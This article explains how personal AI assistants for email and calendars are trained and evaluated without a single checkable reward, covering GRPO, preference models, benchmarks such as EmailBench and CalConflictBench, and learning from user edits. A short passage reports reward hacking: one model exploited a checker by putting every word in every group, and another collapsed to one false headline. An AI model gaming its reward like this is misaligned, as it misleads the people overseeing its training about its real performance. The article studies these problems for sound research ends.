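# Training and evaluating AI assistants on personalised tasks without a single verifiable reward

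## Why managing an inbox gives no single reward to train on

A personal AI assistant is a language model that can read someone's email, calendar and files and act on what it finds. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of an assistant's work can't be checked this way, because the right choice, such as whether to decline a meeting or how blunt to be in a reply, depends on the person it is acting for.

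Assistants of this kind became mass products in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse, which can send email and help with schedules, in the United States on 8 September (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 10 million US downloads within 40 days. OpenAI unveiled its own assistants, called dots, three weeks after Muse and had opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide by 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

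### From a score to a change in behaviour

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In an inbox, an action might be running a search, opening a message or sending an acceptance. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. A verifiable reward is one that a fixed check computes, such as a match with a known answer or a unit test (a small program that runs the model's code and compares the output with the expected one). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

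For tasks without such a check, the established alternative is training on human feedback. People see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and train the policy to score well on it. The usual link between scores and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ for request $x$, then the probability that a person prefers the first is

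$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that a person picks one output over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the person picks each output half the time. If the first output scores 1 point higher, the person picks it 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula includes the request and the output but not the person who chose.

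However the reward arises, training has to turn it into a change in the policy. A common way is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model. The policy makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt competes with the others. The average reward of the group is the baseline. How far an attempt lies above or below it, in units of the group's standard deviation, is its advantage:

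$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a policy tries four times to answer a question and only the first attempt is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, with the sum of squares divided by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.43$. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. If two of the four had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A rare success therefore changes the policy more than a common one, a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation that Lambert (2025) points out in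 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

GRPO therefore needs repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and scores that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Some inbox tasks meet both requirements.

### Finding a fact

*How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes how a team trained a model called ART·E to answer questions whose answers are in an email in the inbox, such as "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" The model can search messages, read one, and return an answer.

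The team used the public archive of about 500,000 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a realistic inbox. To get reference answers for scoring, they gave a language model 20 emails at a time and asked it for questions a user might plausibly ask about them, together with the answers. They then filtered out the questions that sounded unnatural, which left a few thousand.

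During training, a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) used the question and a reference answer to mark ART·E's answer correct or incorrect. This is a little looser than a unit test, and the team had to calibrate how much difference in wording to tolerate. But checking whether two short answers agree is far easier than judging whether an answer is good.

The reward was highest for a correct answer, lower for an admission of failure, and much lower still for a wrong answer. Correct answers reached in fewer steps earned a small bonus. ART·E started from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model that got roughly 40% of the questions right before training and 96% after it. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models that the team prompted but did not train, reached 90%. ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025) reports that the team trained the model with GRPO on a single graphics processor.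 Corbitt puts the computing bill at about $80, plus a week of an experienced engineer's time. Both models are now old, and their ranking matters less than how little the training cost once the reward existed.

A reward that looks sound can still fail to measure the task, and Corbitt gives two examples from other projects. In the first, a model had to sort 16 words into four groups of four. Its reward rose sharply around the fortieth training step because it had put every word into every group, and the checking program didn't count the words per group. In the second, Corbitt fitted a reward model to upvotes on the website Hacker News and used it to train a policy to write titles for articles. The policy improved for about a thousand steps, then began to give every article the same title, a false claim about mass layoffs at Google. Adding a second judge that compared the title with the article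 fixed this. The Hacker News case is more relevant to assistants, because a reward for handling an inbox well would also have to come from people's reactions, and there is often no source text like the article to check the result against.

### Answering an invitation

Suppose the next message in the same inbox is an invitation that clashes with an appointment. The assistant could decline, suggest another time, accept and cancel the appointment, or ask the user. The ART·E team's method of working backwards from the email does not help here, because the email does not contain the answer.

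When the technology journalist Casey Newton tried out a dot, OpenAI's AI agent for work, in September 2026, it declined a request from a radio show that conflicted with Newton's schedule, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That may well have been the right decision for Newton, but a writer with a new book to promote would probably have wanted the dot to ask the station for a different slot. This is a user-dependent outcome, meaning that the correct action depends on the person the task is for, even if the request, the conflict and the available actions are identical.

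Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, write down what training would have to maximise in such cases:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,q)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p_u,q)}\big[R(\tau, p_u, q)\big]$$

Here $u$ is a user and $q$ a request, both drawn from the training data $\mathcal{D}$; $p_u$ is the user's profile; $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$; and $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of situations and actions. The profile has to enter both the policy and the reward, because otherwise the policy could not tell users apart or training would not reward the policy for using the profile. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a day trip to Tokyo, where the same request should lead to museums for one user and to anime sites for another.

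Suppose 100 users receive the same clashing invitation, and 70 want the assistant to decline the meeting while 30 want it to move the meeting. A policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy 70 users by always declining, 30 by always moving, or between 30 and 70 on average by alternating at random. A policy that adapts to each user's preference can satisfy all 100.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. Let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first of two actions. The best uniform policy achieves $\max(\mathbb{E}[z_u],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_u])$ and the best user-aware policy achieves $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_u,\, 1-z_u)]$. Because the maximum is a convex function, the second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the gap between them is

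$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|z_u - \tfrac12\right|\right] - \left|\mathbb{E}[z_u] - \tfrac12\right|$$

With 70 users at $z_u = 1$ and 30 at $z_u = 0$, the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which equals the share of users at $z_u = 0$.

Under the theorem, personalisation helps only when users differ enough to change the best choice. If half the users prefer declining 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, the gap is zero, because declining is the better choice for everyone. The theorem also assumes that the policy knows each user's leaning. If the policy has to guess, and guesses right equally often for both groups, it must be right more than 70% of the time to beat always declining. Below that accuracy, personalising leaves more people unhappy than not personalising.

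Ordinary human-feedback training would produce the crude rule. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to one choice from each of the 100 users gives declining a score $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than moving the meeting, so a policy that maximises this score always declines. The score would be the same whether 30 users reliably want the meeting moved or every user wavers and chooses to move it three times in ten. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

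### Four obstacles in one invitation

Users would still differ even if they all gave the assistant a complete list of their preferences. They do not, so the standard by which a user will judge the result is mostly hidden. Users could state some of it if asked, though each question takes a little of the time the assistant was supposed to save. They have never put some of it into words. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor who has tested both Muse and dots, warns that assistants that volunteer too many suggestions will annoy people into switching them off, but users do not keep a record of how many is too many. The evidence of what a user wants is indirect (old replies, edits, complaints), and a user who does not complain may be content or may not have noticed a problem.

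It is also a problem that a program can check only a little of the result. Fixed checks are of some use in an inbox. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) used 258 of these checks in a test of 206 email and calendar tasks. A check might look for a phrase in the answer or for a folder that ought to exist, but they note that a folder can exist without containing the right messages. Only two of the 258 checks concern sent messages, and 43 of the tasks have no fixed check. A model judge alone grades those tasks, using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria that it applies to the agent's answer and to a shortened log of the agent's actions.

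Their results show that a convenient check can be a poor measure of whether an agent completed its task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight model configurations they ran, passed 33.5% of the tasks, while 99.7% of its calls to the email and calendar tools ran without an error. A policy could therefore earn close to the maximum reward for error-free calls and still fail two tasks in three. The pass rate should be read with some caution because newer models have since appeared, the agents lacked tools that some of the tasks required, and they could not always see the effects of their own earlier actions when they read the mailbox again. However, the gap between the two rates is too wide for these limitations to account for all of it.

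All of these runs also used the inbox of a single fictional user. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it doesn't show whether this user would have wanted a given calendar event. A program that inspects the calendar can confirm only that the event exists, with the right people at the right hour.

Finally, a live inbox cannot go back to an earlier state. The specification for EmailBench includes one command that restores the synthetic mailbox and another that records its state, which GRPO needs to compare several attempts from the same starting point. With real email, once an organiser has read a refusal, a second attempt would start from a different situation. Users would not want an assistant to send the same client four different replies to find out which works best. The damage may also take months to appear. If a snubbed client eventually leaves, hundreds of other actions lie between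 that loss and the email that caused it.

Developers can get around the missing reset by training with a synthetic mailbox and a simulated user, which is a language model or program that plays a user with assigned preferences. A simulated user can receive the same invitation a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting its response. The developer writes the standard it judges by and hides that standard only from the policy. However, the policy learns to please the simulation, and only real people's reactions or records can show how well that carries over to them. Assistants already in use do get such reactions, but only to one attempt at a time.

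### Hard to check, or different for each user

Two of these obstacles are easy to confuse but can occur separately: a task may be hard to check, and the right result may depend on the user. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verification gap" between mathematics or code, where a program can establish correctness, and open-ended tasks, where it cannot. Managing an inbox falls partly in that gap. For example, almost everyone would agree on which messages belong in a folder about a particular lawsuit, but confirming that the assistant moved all of them there could mean reading the entire mailbox. Meeting times, on the other hand, are a matter of preference. Some people refuse meetings before ten o'clock and others prefer them, but once the assistant knows the user's rule, a single line of code can test whether it obeyed.

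Model judges and rubrics address the difficulty of checking, but Zhang and colleagues object that they typically reward generic quality rather than what a particular user prefers. For example, a policy trained with GRPO might answer the clashing invitation four times, declining twice and moving the meeting twice. If all four replies are polite, accurate and complete, a generic judge gives each of them full marks. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about whether the user would rather decline or move the meeting.

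Knowledge of the user has the opposite limitation. A profile might record that someone keeps Thursday afternoons free for writing, which settles whether to decline. It does not settle whether the refusal is tactful, or whether the proposed new time suits the other eleven people. This is presumably why Zhang and colleagues split the reward into a part for general quality and a part for the user's preferences. (The personal part brings a complication of its own, since users also score on different scales.)

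The objection to rubrics applies more to how developers have mostly used them than to the method itself. A developer could write a rubric for one person that includes the line "declines meetings on Thursday afternoons", and a model judge could apply it as easily as any other rubric. But somebody would first have to find out that the line belongs there, and for most users the only evidence is what they did with earlier invitations.

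## Clashing meetings: inferring a user's priorities from repeated choices

*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the Calendar Apprentice, a program that a secretary at Carnegie Mellon University began using in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's diary. When the secretary entered a meeting, the program guessed its length, place, day and starting time from rules it had learned from earlier entries. The secretary could accept or replace each guess. The program was wrong often enough to need this supervision, but every replacement gave it another example to learn from.

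The Calendar Apprentice filled in the details of meetings the professor had already decided to hold. Choosing between clashing meetings is a different problem, because the answer depends on the user's priorities. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this, CalConflictBench, and a training method, also called PEARL. In the test, the model sees several overlapping events and must accept exactly one. The model isn't told the user's priorities, so it has to infer them from the events the user accepted and declined before.

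### Users with hidden rules

The users are synthetic. Li and colleagues interviewed people at research labs and technology companies, studied real calendars and organisation charts, and used these to describe each role, such as professor, PhD student, chief executive or software engineer. Each description lists the role's regular meetings, the usual reasons for a clash, and a small set of priority principles. Each principle has a weight and a trigger, a condition that an event either meets or doesn't, such as a deadline being close.

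They then gave each user a role and its principles, and a script filled the user's calendar with a year of regular, non-overlapping meetings. The model can see the organisation chart and everyone's responsibilities, but not the principles.

The designers create each clash by first labelling a regular event "accepted" or "declined". If the label is "accepted", they generate weaker competitors for the same slot, such as a casual chat against a professor's weekly group meeting. If the label is "declined", they generate one competitor that a principle clearly favours, such as a call with a sponsor about a deadline, and some weaker ones. Either way, exactly one event is correct. Two annotators independently check each clash against the principles, and a third settles their disagreements. The annotators can change the answer if it contradicts the principles, or discard the clash.

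After each decision, the user's true choice is added to the history that the model sees next time, even if the model chose wrongly. A real assistant that wrongly declines a meeting may get no feedback. Because the history records the user's choices rather than the model's, the model's mistakes don't affect the later calendar.

### A year of decisions with little learning

The main test covers ten users from two organisations. Each user faces 104 clashes over a simulated year, which makes 1,040 decisions in all. Li and colleagues report three measures:

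- The average error rate is the share of clashes in which the model accepts the wrong event. An answer in an invalid format also counts as an error.
- The optimal rank distance scores the model's ranking of the events, and despite its name a higher value is better. It is 1 if the correct event comes first and 0 if it comes last. With five events, each place costs 0.25.
- The error reduction rate compares the first quarter of the year with the last. A value of 0.5 means that the error rate halved, and a negative value means that it rose.

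A model choosing at random among five clashing events would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-Think, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, were each wrong 35% of the time, even though they could see the user's last 20 decisions. Their rankings were better than that error rate suggests. GPT-5's average rank score was 0.83, which means it ranked the correct event less than one place from the top on average.

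Neither model learned much about its users. GPT-5's error reduction rate was 0.09 and Qwen3-30B-Think's was 0.16. If both had started the year with an error rate of 38%, GPT-5 would have finished at about 35% and Qwen3-30B-Think at about 32%. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

Li and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, between one and 20 past decisions and found no steady improvement as the history grew, and in some cases a decline. When they prompted a model to write down observations about the past decisions before choosing, its errors increased over the year.

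Most of the models got the first decision of the year wrong between 30% and 44% of the time, when they had almost nothing to go on except the job descriptions and a general sense of what matters at work. So most of the gap between chance and GPT-5's 35% has little to do with knowing the user. The models mostly failed to learn where that general sense was wrong about the user.

The same weakness appears outside synthetic calendars. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) examines how well different methods predict a person's next choice in datasets about travel, cars, beer and banking. One method puts the person's earlier choices in a language model's prompt. Another uses the language model only for a first estimate of the person's preferences, then updates that estimate statistically after each choice. The statistical method was never significantly worse than the prompted model, and on four of the datasets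 it was better by up to 17 percentage points.

### One clash through PEARL

PEARL starts from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It gives the model a place to write down what it has inferred about the user, and uses reinforcement learning to teach it to keep good notes and act on them.

The model keeps its notes in the Strategy Hub, a list of at most ten strategies, each written in ordinary language and up to 350 characters long. The list is empty at the start of the year and carries over from one clash to the next. At each clash, the model can read the list, rewrite it, or commit to a decision, which ends the round.

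In an example from Li and colleagues, James Carter, a fictional PhD student in a biomedical lab, has five overlapping events on the afternoon of 3 January: a short planning meeting with the professor and two senior researchers, a calibration check on the imaging equipment, a session to speed up a data-processing script, a reading group and a résumé workshop. Two days earlier Carter accepted a planning session for the PhD qualifying exam and declined four other events, including one about the weekly lab meeting.

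Suppose this is the second clash in a training run. The model opens the Hub and looks at the earlier decision. It might then write a strategy such as "puts research milestones ahead of routine meetings". Next it ranks the five events and accepts the one at the top. Say it puts the script session first and the equipment check second. The correct answer is the equipment check, because a missed calibration could spoil experiments. The round then earns four rewards:

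- The format reward is 1, because the answer is valid.
- The decision reward is 0, because the model accepted the wrong event.
- The ranking reward is 0.75, because the correct event came second out of five.
- The Hub reward is 1, because the model updated its strategies.

The total is a weighted sum. The weights on format and decision stay fixed, while the other two change with the round number $t$ out of $N$ rounds:

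$$\lambda_t^{\text{ranking}} = 0.5\,\frac{t}{N}, \qquad \lambda_t^{\text{Hub}} = 0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{N}\right)$$

A training run has 20 rounds, so in round 2 the weights are 0.05 for the ranking and 0.45 for the Hub. Carter's clash then earns 0.0375 for a nearly correct ranking and 0.45 for taking notes. The same actions in round 20 would earn 0.375 for the ranking and nothing for the notes. The weights change because early in the year the model has too little evidence to infer the user's priorities, so collecting evidence is the most useful thing it can do. Later it should have enough, so it is rewarded for applying those priorities.

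The Hub reward scores a useless note as highly as a good one. Good notes increase the reward only by leading to better decisions in later rounds, so training can reinforce them only if it credits early rounds for what happens afterwards.

PEARL does this through the way it computes the advantage. Like the GRPO method described earlier, it makes several attempts at the same task, here eight runs through the same 20 clashes. But it doesn't give each run a single score. For run $i$ and round $t$, it adds up the rewards $\tilde r$ from that round to the end, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can shrink the later ones, and compares the sum with those of the other runs at the same round:

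$$G_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{N}\gamma^{\tau-t}\,\tilde r_{\tau,i}, \qquad \hat A_{t,i} = \frac{G_{t,i}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of the eight sums and $\sigma_t$ is their standard deviation. Suppose that from round 2 onwards two runs collect 10 points, four collect 9 and two collect 8. The average is 9 and the standard deviation about 0.71. What the two best runs did in round 2 gets an advantage of +1.41, what the two worst did gets −1.41, and the other four get zero. If the best runs wrote a note about Carter in round 2 that helped in rounds 5, 9 and 14, training makes writing such a note more likely. (They may also have been lucky later on, which is why this takes many repetitions.)

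Comparing runs round by round is fair because, in each round, every run faces the same clash with the same history of true choices, and only the contents of the Hub differ. Li and colleagues chose this comparison over a single baseline for the whole run because the changing weights make rewards in different rounds hard to compare, and they expected later rounds to dominate otherwise.

After the decision, the history shows that Carter accepted the equipment check. At the next clash, the model can revise its strategy, perhaps to "protects experiments first, even over meetings with the professor".

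### The gains and the missing comparisons

Li and colleagues compared PEARL with three other uses of Qwen3-4B. In the first, they only prompted the model. In the second, they also gave it the Strategy Hub, but still did not train it. In the third, they trained it without the Hub, using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers, and treated each clash as a separate example. The figures below are all for five clashing events.

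| Method | Average error rate | Error reduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80% | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 45% | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-4B with the Hub, untrained | 41% | 0.048 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 35% | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, prompted | 35% | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 0.325 |
| PEARL | 12% | 0.761 |

PEARL made about a third as many errors as GPT-5, with a far smaller model and around 40 GPU hours of training. Its error reduction rate would mean, for example, that an error rate of 20% in the first quarter of the year fell to about 5% in the last. It also kept improving over 104 clashes, although it was trained on runs of only 20.

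It is much less clear which part of PEARL produced the improvement. The Hub alone did little, so training was necessary. However, the fine-tuned model differs from PEARL in three ways, because it has no Hub, learned by imitation and saw each clash in isolation. Li and colleagues conclude that the result validates the need for reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't show how well a fine-tuned model with a Hub would have done, or one trained by reinforcement learning without a Hub. They also didn't remove any of the four rewards, hold the changing weights constant or go back to a single advantage per run. The changing weights and the round-by-round advantage are sensible ideas, but neither has been tested on its own.

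For training, Li and colleagues generated four organisations with ten users each, pooled the 40 calendars, and randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to validation. They also report no test on an organisation or set of roles absent from the training data. PEARL could therefore have learned during training what lab students and chief executives in these organisations tend to prefer, and the fine-tuned model's 27% suggests that such general knowledge helps a lot. That knowledge can't easily explain the improvement within the year, though, because a fixed idea of what PhD students want would help as much in January as in December. So PEARL probably also learned to infer something from each user's choices, but the results don't show how well that would carry over to a hospital or a law firm, for example.

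### What the hidden rule guarantees

The decision reward is verifiable because it compares the model's choice with a stored answer. The right meeting depends on the user, but the designers invented the user, so they know which meeting is right. PEARL's success therefore shows that a model can learn a consistent rule from examples, but leaves open whether real people have such a rule.

The rule behind a user's choices is easier to find in these clashes than it might be in real life. The designers gave every clash a clear winner, and the annotators removed or corrected cases that didn't fit. This tends to exclude near-ties, where a user might go either way and regret it, though these are the clashes people would most like help with. The principles are also set by role, so the test covers differences between a professor and a student better than differences between two students in the same lab.

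Some of the answers CalConflictBench counts as correct seem to reflect its designers' own judgement. Li and colleagues describe a clash between a doctor's appointment and a meeting about a moderately serious technical failure. GPT-5 was marked correct for prioritising the appointment, and Qwen3-32B was marked wrong for prioritising the meeting. They argue that medical appointments are hard to move and a colleague can cover the meeting. Many people would agree, but an engineer who had caused the failure might well postpone a routine check-up. A real assistant could also try to move the appointment or ask the user, but the benchmark gives no credit for either.

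The same device appears in a simpler setting in Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. A simulated traveller has hidden weights for departure time, duration, stops and price. Over five rounds an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the traveller preferred. The ideal learner here is a small program that starts with a probability for every possible set of weights $\theta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice $c_i$ from the options $O_i$:

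$$P(\theta \mid D_{\le i}) \propto P(c_i \mid O_i, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid D_{\le i-1})$$

where $D_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ rounds. If the traveller turns down a cheap flight with two stops for an expensive direct one, sets of weights that put price above everything else become less likely.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of one language model, one trained on the traveller's true choices and the other on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The first agreed with the program 69% of the time and the second 84%, while the untrained model was close to chance, which is one in three. This measure favours the second model because it scores agreement with the program that model was trained on. Training on true choices might still work less well, because the assistant has no evidence in the first round and can match the traveller only by luck, yet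 the training treats that lucky guess as a skill. PEARL's decision reward has the same flaw, because its weight is as high in round 1 as in round 20.

They also made some of the traveller's five choices random. Neither trained model did significantly worse with one random choice, but both did with three. A little inconsistency may therefore be harmless, but these methods depend on the user mostly following a rule.

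Several other works question whether users follow a fixed rule. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) presents 541 cases in which a user's history isn't enough to determine what they want. In 121 of them the user goes back and forth, for example by taking up a habit, dropping it and trying again. *Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further and models users who have no opinion about some feature of a product until the assistant brings it up. Both also rely on simulations, so they show that designers can write users without a fixed rule, but offer little evidence of how common such people are. Li and colleagues concede that tiredness, stress or not being in the mood for meetings can decide a real clash, and calendars record none of these.

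Which method works best can also depend on how consistently a user follows a habit. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), agents that counted a user's past choices did worse than agents that sometimes tried an uncertain option to learn more, and the gap widened when the simulated habits became less regular. PEARL doesn't need to experiment this way because it always finds out what the user would have chosen, but an assistant in a real inbox often won't learn this.

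Inconsistency also limits how low the error rate can go. If a user follows a rule in 80% of clashes and otherwise picks one of five events at random, an assistant that knew the rule perfectly would match the user's choice 84% of the time. Its error rate of 16% would be higher than PEARL's 12%. With synthetic users, the designers know that a perfect score is possible. A real diary records the choices but not the rule, so a 16% error rate could come from a perfect assistant with an erratic user or a mediocre assistant with a consistent one.

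## Email drafts: learning from the user's corrections

When a user accepts one of five clashing meetings, an assistant learns only which of the five the user preferred. A corrected email contains more information, because the user writes out the better answer. Someone who changes "I would be delighted to attend" to "Fine, see you there" has shown how the draft fell short. Developers have to pay annotators to compare outputs, but they get these corrections for free, because users edit drafts that they are about to send under their own names.

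### Counting the changes

Edit cost is how much of a draft the user changes before accepting it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) measures it with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

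Suppose an assistant drafts "I hope you are well. Could we meet on Thursday at ten?" and the user sends "Could we meet on Friday at ten?" The user deleted five words and replaced one, so the word-level edit distance, ignoring punctuation, is 6. Dividing this by the draft's 12 words gives 0.5. This division makes long and short emails easier to compare.

The greeting accounts for five of those six changes, but the wrong day would have done more damage. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives a similar example, in which correcting a temperature from 273 K to 298 K changes only a few characters. The size of an edit measures how much the user typed and is only a rough guide to how bad the draft was.

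### Writing down the preference behind an edit

Gao and colleagues call their framework PRELUDE, short for preference learning from user's direct edits. An assistant handles a series of $T$ requests. Before each draft $y_t$ it infers from earlier edits what the user wants, and afterwards it sees the user's version $y'_t$. The aim is to keep the total edit cost low:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

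Early drafts count as much as late ones, so an assistant that learns slowly pays for it.

Their method, CIPHER, never changes the model's weights. It stores what it learns as short written descriptions, which the user can read and correct. For each new email it goes through four steps:

1. It finds the most similar earlier requests (one or five, depending on the version) and looks up the preference it stored with each.
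2. If it found several, the language model merges them into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing".
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft. If the edit cost exceeds a threshold, the model works out a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores it. Otherwise CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

The threshold is there because a model that has to explain an unchanged draft tends to conclude that the user has no preferences.

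CIPHER looks for similar requests because people write differently to a friend than to a manager. In the email test, the simulated user had four sets of preferences, one for each kind of source material, and the assistant wasn't told which set applied. GPT-4 played the user. It first checked whether each draft satisfied the preferences, and edited only the drafts that didn't. Without this check, GPT-4 changed every draft, including the good ones.

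Over 200 emails, the user's edits totalled 31,103 tokens, or about 156 per email, when the assistant learned nothing. The best version of CIPHER reduced this total to 8,391, about 42 per email. When the assistant knew the user's true preferences, the total was 1,851. Putting five similar past edits straight into the prompt hardly helped, with a total of 30,949 at best. On a second task, summarising documents, CIPHER reduced edits by 31%, compared with 73% for emails.

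An assistant can evidently save a user a lot of typing with only a loose idea of what they want. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preferences for that kind of email than to the other three sets of preferences, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. It happened 36% of the time for the version of CIPHER whose drafts needed the least editing, and 49% of the time for the version whose drafts needed the most. With only three runs and widely varying amounts of editing, that order may be luck.

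Three people also edited some of the summaries. On average, they changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those written with the true preferences. But Gao and colleagues told the editors which preferences to edit towards, so this is only weak evidence of how people would edit to their own taste.

### Three uses of one edit

An overlapping group of researchers later asked how to train the model itself on edits. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) start from a log of $n$ requests $x_i$, drafts $y_i$ and edited versions $y'_i$. They point out that each entry supports three kinds of training that researchers usually study separately.

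The simplest is to treat the edited version as a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning makes the policy $\pi$ more likely to write what the user sent, by maximising this average over all $n$ entries:

$$L_{\text{demo}}(\pi) = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

The rejected draft plays no part in this. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both texts, on the assumption that a user who turned one into the other prefers the result. It needs no separate reward model. Let

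$$s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

measure how much more likely the policy is to write $y$ than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that wrote the drafts, with $\beta$ a constant. DPO then maximises

$$L_{\text{pair}}(\pi) = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, \log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i,y'_i) - s_\pi(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. The quantity rises when the policy becomes more likely than the old model to write the Friday email, or less likely to write the Thursday one.

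Finally, the edit cost $c_i$ can serve as a grade for the draft. A second model $f$ learns to predict the cost of any draft, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\; \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, \big(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\big)^2, \qquad \hat\pi_{\text{RL}} = \arg\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\bar f(x,y) + s_\pi(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\bar f$ is a cautious version of $\hat f$ that predicts the largest correction still compatible with the log. This keeps the policy from exploiting drafts unlike any that users have edited. The last term penalises departures from the old model. This training uses only the size of the correction, not its wording.

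### Thorough editors and partial editors

Which use works best depends on how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal policy, which has the best balance of low edit cost and closeness to the old model. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

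If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write a short email as a long one, users must be four times as likely to shorten a long draft as to lengthen a short one. Individual edits can be erratic, but on balance they improve the draft. The assumption also requires that the user has at least some probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best possible email.

Together these imply that editing closes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance between the drafts and the ideal. Up to a fifth of the distance may remain if $\gamma$ is 0.8, and up to nine tenths if it is 0.1. A policy that imitates the edited emails will remain this far from the ideal however many it is trained on, so supervised fine-tuning suits cases where users edit thoroughly or the drafts were already good.

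DPO can cope with half-finished edits because it learns to prefer the edited version over the draft. Under the assumption, the pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but they have to cover the kinds of email the policy might write. Learning from cost doesn't rely on the assumption. It needs the least data when costs are simple to predict and the old model already writes good drafts fairly often.

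Misra and colleagues construct an example in which the assumption holds, but they don't check it against real edits. The assumption could easily fail, because many people will delete an unwanted sentence but won't bother to add a missing one. DPO would then train the model to write shorter emails than they want.

Since no method is always best, they try two combinations. One, early ensembling, trains a single policy on the supervised and DPO objectives together. The other, late ensembling, trains several policies separately and chooses among them for each new draft. It picks the policy with the lowest value of

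$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the policy's total edit cost so far, $N(\pi)$ is the number of drafts it has written, $t$ is the number of the current draft, and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. The first term favours policies that have needed little editing, and the second gives a chance to those with few attempts.

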